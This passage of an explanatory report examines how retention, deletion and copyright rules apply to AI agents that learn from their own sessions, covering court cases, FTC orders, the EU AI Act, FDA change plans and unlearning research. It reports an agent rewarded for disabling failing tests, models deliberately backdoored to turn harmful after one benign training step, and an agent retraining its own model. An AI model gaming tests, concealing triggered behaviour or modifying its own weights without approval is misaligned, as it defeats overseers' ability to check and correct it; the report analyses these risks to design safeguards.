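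OpenAI filed an appeal in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case was still under appeal when the Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs. That judgment isn't final either, according to the music site laut.de's *GEMA gewinnt gegen Suno* (2026). The EU's top court may settle part of the question in a Hungarian case about Google. In November 2026, an adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

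### Photographs in London

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still claimed that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), decided on 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. She accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, which Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, identifies as one of the judgment's main points of guidance. A model file could therefore be an infringing copy in principle, but only if it was or contained a copy. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights "have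 never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). It didn't matter that the developers had copied Getty's photographs to train the model.

The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because both courts asked what the model contained. The Munich judges had seen the model output the lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion held only patterns. A model that reliably reproduced a protected text would be a harder case for an English court that followed the London judge's reasoning.

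Getty argues on appeal that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no actual copy. The judge gave permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, infringement would depend on how the developer made the model, and a test of what the model can reproduce would be a poor defence.

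Copyright doesn't protect an address or the order in which to build a project. But the maintenance agent's trajectories also contain its customers' source code, which copyright usually protects. A customer who lets the agent repair code has not necessarily let the company train on it. If the trained model wrote out a long stretch of that code in response to a simple request, the customer could use the Munich reasoning to argue that the company still held a copy after 2 July.

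### Orders to destroy a model

The EDPB leaves national authorities to decide what to do about a model when they find a violation. They can impose a fine, order the company to erase the data it used unlawfully or, if it can't separate that data from the rest, order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and an authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Deleting a whole model because of one address would be hard to justify, especially if the company could restore the checkpoint from before 4 June.

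The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further in several settlements and orders.

| Company | Year | What it did | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Collected Facebook users' data by deception | Algorithms that originated from the data |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Trained face recognition on users' photos and kept photos after promising to delete them | Models developed with the photos |
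| WW International | 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | Models developed with the data |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | Algorithms developed with the images |

Everalbum is the closest case to the example. It ran a photo storage app and told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. The FTC required it to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data.

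That wording applies whether or not anyone could get a face back out of the model. If an order used the same words about Monday's episode, it would cover the checkpoint of 4 June and every later version that started from it. Unlearning the address wouldn't exempt the model, because the company would still have used Monday's episode to develop it. The company would have to go back to the earlier checkpoint or rebuild the model.

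Such an order is unlikely in the example. Each order binds only the company it names, and in each of these cases the company had also mishandled the underlying data. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid agreed to their orders, so those cases did not test the limits of the FTC's authority in court. But a company that promises customers it will delete everything after 30 days, and keeps a model trained on the data, risks being accused of deception if the promise doesn't mention the model.

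### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Large AI companies write their terms to avoid this problem. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer products, including its coding agent, to choose whether it could train on their sessions. It keeps sessions for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if not. It does not use deleted conversations in future training. If a user later withdraws consent, Anthropic stops using their stored sessions for new training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

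According to its ChatGPT help pages, OpenAI deletes a conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it keeps the conversation for legal or security reasons or has already separated it from the user's identity. If a user opts out of training, OpenAI stops training on their new conversations, but the opt-out does not change models it has already trained. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers.

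These terms set an end date for the record and a cut-off for its use in future training, but they set no end date for the weights. If the maintenance company copied Anthropic's approach, the customer's request of 10 June would keep the address out of the next training run but would not change the model of 4 June. Such a term is honest and would probably answer a complaint of deception, but it cannot waive Article 17. If the model holds personal data in the EDPB's sense, the customer has the same right to erasure regardless of the terms.

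### Changes fixed in advance

Privacy and copyright law do little to govern a habit that an agent learned from its own record and that contains nobody's personal data or protected work. Rules for products that keep learning fit this case better.

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of AI as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or controlling a water supply. If a high-risk system continues to learn once it is in use, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become input for future operations, which the Act calls feedback loops. An agent that trains on its own trajectories creates a feedback loop by design. If a high-risk agent earned a reward for a shortcut, such as editing a test so that it passes, the company would need a safeguard before training on that episode, such as a reviewer who checks rewarded episodes for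 edited tests.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documents don't count as substantial. The company could declare that its agent would learn build orders and retrain weekly, but it would not have declared that the agent would learn to disable tests. This new habit would count as a substantial modification if it affected the system's compliance with the Act or changed its intended purpose, and the company would have to notice it before reporting it. The declared change envelope proposed by Usama and Qadir is one way to look for such changes, though it worked only for short decisions.

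The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary software maintenance agent would probably not be high-risk, but one that served as a safety component in a power grid could be.

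The Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company covered by this rule couldn't delete every log after 30 days. It would need to separate the record of what the agent did from the customer's address.

US medical device law applies the same idea in more detail. A manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to a device. A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application and then make the changes in the plan without a new review. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software describes the planned changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits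 and risks. The plan can include updates the software makes automatically, but the device must keep its intended use.

If the agent maintained software inside an insulin pump, the company would have to specify its tests before training on any of the three episodes. A plan that tested each new version on tasks with failing safety checks could catch Tuesday's habit on Thursday evening, before release. The company could then reject the update without knowing which episode had caused the problem. A plan to learn from whatever happened that week would be too vague to pass review, so the company would probably have to limit the agent to a few kinds of lesson, such as build orders. Device makers must also keep their quality records for at least two years after releasing a device. These records would probably include the test results behind each update, but not necessarily the trajectories.

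## Where retention rules could apply to weight updates

The legal rules that suit a learning agent best apply either before training, like a change plan, or to a whole version of the model, like an order to destroy it. In both cases, nobody has to find a single episode inside the weights. One can argue that every retention rule for weights has to work like this, from three premises:

- Rules on expiry, provenance and deletion need separate items to act on.
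- Episodes that training has merged into shared weights are no longer separate items.
- Nobody can yet check unlearning well enough to make up for this.

If all three premises are true, the company has to apply its rule to an episode before training on it. Afterwards it can act only on the training log and on whatever holds the episode's effect, such as an adapter or a checkpoint. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) supports the argument only in part, because it describes expiry, provenance and deletion of single records as substantially harder in weights than in an external store, rather than impossible. Each premise also has counterexamples.

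### Rules that need no separate items

Differential privacy and a nightly pull towards the base model both work without anyone finding a particular record, but neither makes an episode expire on a set date. Differential privacy caps the influence of Monday's episode at the same level on 4 June as on 1 July, and the nightly pull weakens all learned changes together.

A cap also depends on what counts as one record, which is harder to settle for a personal agent than for a shared model. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain why in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*. A developer of a shared model can hide one person's contribution among thousands of others. A personal agent's personal data all comes from one person, so a cap strong enough to hide their whole history would leave the agent with nothing to learn. The developer has to protect something smaller, such as a single fact.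 The cap protects a fact less each time another record repeats it, so someone must first work out which records contain it, and that again requires separate items.

The premise therefore holds for expiry, provenance and deletion, but not for limits, because a company can restrict what any one session contributes to a shared model without locating that session in the weights.

### Episodes that stay separate

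Some methods keep memories apart inside a model. Siavoshian and colleagues removed one set of facts from their memory units and left the others almost untouched, and gradient routing sends labelled knowledge into reserved weights. These methods work because someone decided before training where each memory would go. The memory units and reserved weights are therefore containers, which is consistent with the argument's conclusion.

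Timing is a more serious objection. On the evening of Thursday 4 June, the company still has the old checkpoint, all three trajectories and a record of one short training run. It could repeat the run without Monday's episode in about the time the first run took. Separating the episode becomes impractical only as later updates build on it and the nightly job deletes the trajectories. The time a company has to undo an update exactly depends on how often it trains, ranging from weeks if it trains once a month to almost none if it trains every five hours.

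This is a reason to train rarely and in large batches, and research on editing facts directly into weights provides another. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, one editing method caused catastrophic forgetting in GPT-J after about 1,400 edits made one after another, but it put 10,000 facts into the same model in a single batch. A method that wrote its edits to a separate set of weights still worked after 3,000 edits in a row.

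### Checking that an episode is gone

If the company deletes an unmerged adapter, restores an old checkpoint or retrains a shard, it can show that the deletion worked by documenting the steps, without testing the model, because these methods discard the weights that the episode affected. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights in use instead, so the company needs evidence that the episode's effect is gone.

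Lin and colleagues find that nobody has yet certified the removal of an item from both a long-running agent's memory and its model's parameters. They count the procedure in *Agentic Unlearning*, which cleans both, as experimental evidence only.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two models can give identical outputs for every possible input and still behave differently after the same training step. Black-box testing, a common method in which the tester sends inputs to a model and examines its outputs, can therefore never be enough to show how a model will behave after an update.

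Two models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training step. A simplified model, for example, multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. In model A both weights are 1, and in model B they are 10 and 0.1. Both models return every input unchanged, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. A training step of size 0.1 then raises the output for the input 1. The slope for each weight depends on the size of the other weight, so B's small weight gets a large increase.

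| Model | Weights before | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

In a real network the two weights are tables, *W*₁ and *W*₂. Replacing them with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because *A* and *A*⁻¹ cancel. Bakman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, someone can choose *A* so that one training step on harmless data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

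They also produced such models in practice, by training them instead of choosing *A*. They started with a three-billion-weight Llama model and a seven-billion-weight Mistral model. The training rewarded each model for behaving well before one further training step on 32 harmless examples and for misbehaving after it. In the privacy experiment, the misbehaviour was revealing facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The altered Llama model scored 0 on those facts before the step and 1, the maximum, after it.

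Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained this fragility into their models, and they don't claim that ordinary training often produces it. But a milder form occurs in ordinary unlearning, where supposedly forgotten facts have returned after fine-tuning on related facts and even after rounding the weights.

The proof covers only tests of inputs and outputs. Because the company has the weights, it can also apply a practice update to a copy and test the copy, which would show the difference between A and B. A practice update gives evidence about similar updates, so the premise still holds, but only for approximate methods.

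### DeChant's four principles

In early 2025, when few agents kept long memories, DeChant's *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* proposed four principles for them. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. DeChant expected most designers to use a separate store that the agent searches, and warned that memories spread throughout a model would be hard to remove. The principles help show what a company gives up when it trains a model on episodes instead of keeping them in a separate store.

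People can directly interpret memories stored as text or video, but not those stored in weights. DeChant also accepts indirect methods, such as asking whether an agent has ever done a certain thing. Indirect methods work for some weight updates. Minder and colleagues' agent could usually name the subject of a narrow fine-tuning run from the change in a model's internal signals. But an engineer can't ask a model what happened on a particular day and rely on the answer.

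Adding memories to an agent's weights is easy. The company can train its agent on a good example of repairing a failing test, even if the agent never had that experience. DeChant suggests adding bad episodes too, as warnings, and PEAM does something similar when it trains on a failure paired with a later success. But deleting a single memory from the weights fails. Deletion also falls short in practice with text stores, because people can't ask to delete memories they don't know about. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an audit of 2,050 real ChatGPT memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without telling the user.

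An adapter satisfies the principle of detachable memory only until it is merged into the weights. DeChant gives a reason for this principle besides privacy. An agent with internet access can find almost any public information, so its own history is the easiest information to keep from it. An operator might want to withhold that history if, for example, the agent could work out from past safety audits when the next one was due or what it would contain. Once training has merged the history into the weights, the operator can no longer withhold it.

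The ban on editing is meant to stop an agent from raising its reward by changing its record of what it did. DeChant allows the agent to write a memory once, when it forms. TMEM's agent follows this rule when it writes question-and-answer pairs, but each new set of pairs also changes the weights that hold the earlier ones, so the agent alters old memories whenever it adds a new one. TMEM's reinforcement learning also rewards the agent for writing whatever pairs raise its score.

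A company could come closest to the four principles by giving each user their own adapter and having a separate program train it from a saved, readable list of examples. It still could not delete one episode from the adapter without retraining.

### What may enter the weights

The simplest rule to apply is a list of material the company never trains on, because the company can apply it while each episode is still a separate file. Recordings of safety tests belong on the list, for the reason DeChant gives. So do episodes in which the agent edited the tests that decided its reward, at least until a person has reviewed them. That rule would have excluded Tuesday's episode from training on Thursday evening.

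Personal details call for a different method, because an episode that contains an address may also contain a useful lesson. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, which runs on the user's device and replaces sensitive text with labelled placeholders before uploading the result to a memory store. A table on the device records what each placeholder stands for. The company could make the same substitution before training, so that its agent learned that a customer lives at "ADDRESS_1". If it then deleted the table's row for "ADDRESS_1" on 1 July, the placeholder in the weights would no longer refer to anything.

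This would turn a rule about weights back into a rule about notes. But it would remove only the details the program recognises. Lin and colleagues warn that someone may still infer personal facts from placeholders that appear together or from the agent's actions. A model trained on many episodes could do the same, much as GPT-3.5 inferred that an unnamed city was Paris.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a stricter rule, that only patterns an agent has verified repeatedly should enter the weights. The agent would first test and summarise its experience in an external store, then select episodes by how new, useful and frequent they are, and only then train the verified lessons into adapters. When new evidence contradicted the weights, the agent would write the lesson out as text again and correct it.

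The address would fail this test because it is a detail from one bug report, and the agent learns nothing about its work from it. The build order would pass after a few successful builds. Tuesday's shortcut might also pass, because if the agent disabled failing tests in ten projects and earned a reward each time, the pattern would look well verified. Verification therefore has to use something other than the reward the agent learned from, such as a reviewer or a second set of tests that the agent can't change.

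The rule may also need more time than a 30-day limit allows. If the company builds a project every three months, the first record would always expire before a second build could confirm the lesson. The company could solve this by keeping lessons that contain no personal data longer than the trajectories they came from. The lesson "Build the database first" could stay in the notes for a year, while Wednesday's full trajectory would expire on 3 July.

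### Separate adapters and separate permission

If a company keeps each person's history in an unmerged adapter, it can meet a deletion request simply by deleting the file. At CLAM's size, about seven megabytes, adapters for a million users would take up about seven terabytes, which is little for a company with that many customers. Lin and colleagues also describe PRISP, a method that keeps what is learned about each user separate from a shared starting point. A provider that never receives the history or the personal part can't leak either, but anyone who can query the finished model may still extract some of that information.

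The adapter is itself a record. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) treats a LoRA adapter as a memory unit that a developer can plug into a model and that can reproduce memorised text faithfully. Each adapter therefore needs an owner, an end date and protection against copying. The company would also have to avoid training the shared model on sessions that used an adapter, or the user's details could pass into weights that everyone uses.

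Separate authorisation for training would address cases like Irregular's, in which an agent retrained the model it ran on. An agent allowed to use training tools would need further permission to put new weights into service. The server could refuse to load any weights file unless a named person had approved its hash.

The company has to control who can replace the weights file. Telling the agent not to train itself, or taking away its training tools, would be weaker, since capable models can propose fine-tuning unprompted and can edit their weights directly.

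A shared model on a five-hour cycle would be updated 144 times a month, too often for a person to review each update seriously. The company would have to authorise a procedure instead, stating which data it may use and which tests each version must pass. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, says a company should record users' consent and the permissions on each source, number its memories and checkpoints, and be able to undo changes to either. Qiu also wants separate audits for undoing a memory and undoing a model update. Without them, a company might delete a bad note, see the agent's behaviour improve, and miss that a later version of the model had already learned from the note.

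### Tests before each release

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend release gating, which means holding back a system until it passes set tests. A change control plan could require the same kind of check for a habit such as disabling tests.

Bakman and colleagues' other experiments show where this rule can fail. They gave their altered Llama model 500 harmful requests, trained it for one step on harmless data, and then gave it the requests again. They had also trained it to become dishonest after that step, so they measured how many trivia questions it answered correctly.

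| Data for the one training step | Ordinary model, safe answers | Altered model, safe answers | Altered model, correct trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 97.5% | 95.4% | 54.9% |
| The 32 examples used to prepare it | 97.3% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Other examples from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| A different collection of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% |
| Maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 54.9% |

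The altered model would have passed a release test, but after one training step on ordinary instructions it gave harmful answers to most of the requests. A step on maths problems did little, so a company that rehearsed its next update on maths problems would have missed the fault. With steps a tenth as large, Bakman and colleagues could not produce a model that passed the tests beforehand and failed them afterwards.

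These results undermine a policy of testing a model once and then letting it learn. Testing the version that users will get would still catch the altered model, which fails as soon as someone tests it after the step. An agent like TMEM's changes its weights several times within a task, long after its release tests. A company that used one would have to test it after a range of likely updates, and limit the damage from an untested update by discarding the adapter when the task ends.

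A supplier of open weights could also build such a fault into a model on purpose. If the maintenance company downloaded its base model from a supplier it didn't know well, it could test the model thoroughly and still activate the hidden behaviour through its own harmless training on 4 June. Testing the new version that evening would catch the fault if the tests covered that behaviour.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Qiu points out that poisoned notes or tool results can change how an agent acts after its checkpoint has passed a safety test. The company should therefore test the agent together with the notes it will use.

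### Keeping records in order to delete them

To delete an episode exactly from merged weights, a company has to rebuild the model from all the other episodes, so it must have kept those records. Suppose the company had deleted all three trajectories straight after training on 4 June, to protect its customers. When the customer asked for erasure on 10 June, the company could have removed the address exactly only by returning to the old checkpoint, which would also have removed the build order. If it had kept the trajectories, it could have retrained on Tuesday's and Wednesday's and lost only Monday's.

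The longer a shared model stays in service and learns from new sessions, the more past sessions the company needs to rebuild it without one of them. After a year of daily training, the company needs up to a year of sessions, but a 30-day rule on trajectories would leave it with about a twelfth of them. It can keep records for as long as any model trained on them is in use, which defeats the purpose of the rule, or it can delete them on time and accept that it can only undo training by the month or by the version.

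The conflict is easier to manage if each adapter covers only one user or one day. With one adapter per user, a rebuild needs only that user's records. With one adapter per day, the company can drop the oldest adapter when its records expire, so it never has to rebuild for expiry. The company could also keep less than the full trajectory. If an agent trains on question-and-answer pairs, a rebuild needs only those pairs, which are much shorter than the session and easier to check for personal details. The company could lock them in a store that only the rebuilding program can open. Even with these measures, a company can't keep a single set of weights for everyone, delete all records on time and still remove any one episode exactly.

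### Learning in text or in weights

The company could avoid most of these problems by keeping its agent's memory in notes. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, argued for this in a December 2025 post. People can read and correct notes, and notes work with any model, so an agent keeps what it has learned when its developer replaces the model. Letta's advice for making an agent forget something is "just delete the tokens". By contrast, a company that trains on many users' sessions has to choose between a separate model for each person and shared weights that may leak one person's data to another.

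*Panini* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a system that learns by building a structured memory in text. The paper calls learning in weights promising but delicate, because trained weights entangle knowledge with skills.

Ren and colleagues, who built TMEM, object that an agent that keeps notes can look things up in them but doesn't learn from them. Its weights stay the same, so a past event affects a decision only if the harness puts the right note back into the input. If a summary left out a detail, the agent has no other way to use it. They contrast this with human memory, in which the same brain tissue stores experience and does the thinking.

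Their point about lost details is sound, and TMEM did score higher than a running summary. But notes can also change an agent's behaviour greatly. SE-Agent's notes on its own successes made it refuse far fewer malware requests. Letta describes an agent as its weights plus its input, so two copies of a model with different notes can act as different agents.

Some of Letta's objections to weights have weakened too. Letta argued in the post that models are too large to save a copy after every update, but an adapter of a few megabytes is small enough. RPMem also transferred a user's memory from one model to another without storing any text.

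Notes can become less useful when an agent keeps rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. They had it write lessons from the correct solutions and update them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

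Stronger models had the same trouble over a longer run, even when they could inspect, correct and delete their own notes. The table shows the share of puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents merged lessons from unrelated tasks and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Agents that could choose what to store mostly kept the original episodes, and they solved twice as many puzzles as agents that had to turn every episode into a lesson.

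This weakens the case for text as a way to learn. It also conflicts with the 30-day rule, because the safest memory in these tests was the full record of past episodes, which the rule deletes. If the company kept only short lessons after 30 days, it would have no original records for correcting a lesson that had gone wrong.

Even so, text remains much easier to govern, because an engineer can find a faulty note and undo it. For the maintenance company, notes are the better place for customer information and new lessons. Training makes more sense for a lesson that the agent uses every day, reviewers have checked and contains nothing personal, such as the build order of its main project.

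Letta's forecasts suggest that this advantage may shrink. In a June 2026 post, Letta acknowledged that notes become generic and lose detail as agents refine them. It expects future agents to write memories in compressed forms or new languages that people can't understand. Such notes would still be stored as separate, dated entries that could be deleted, but a reviewer could no longer check their contents.

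Letta also predicts that agents will eventually train their text memories into their weights to save computing. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that practical learning in weights may be closer than most people assume. If so, a company will need to apply its retention rules when notes become training data. Each note still has a source and an end date at that point, and the update log can record which notes went into which adapter. When a note expires, the company could find the adapters trained on it and rebuild them from the remaining notes.
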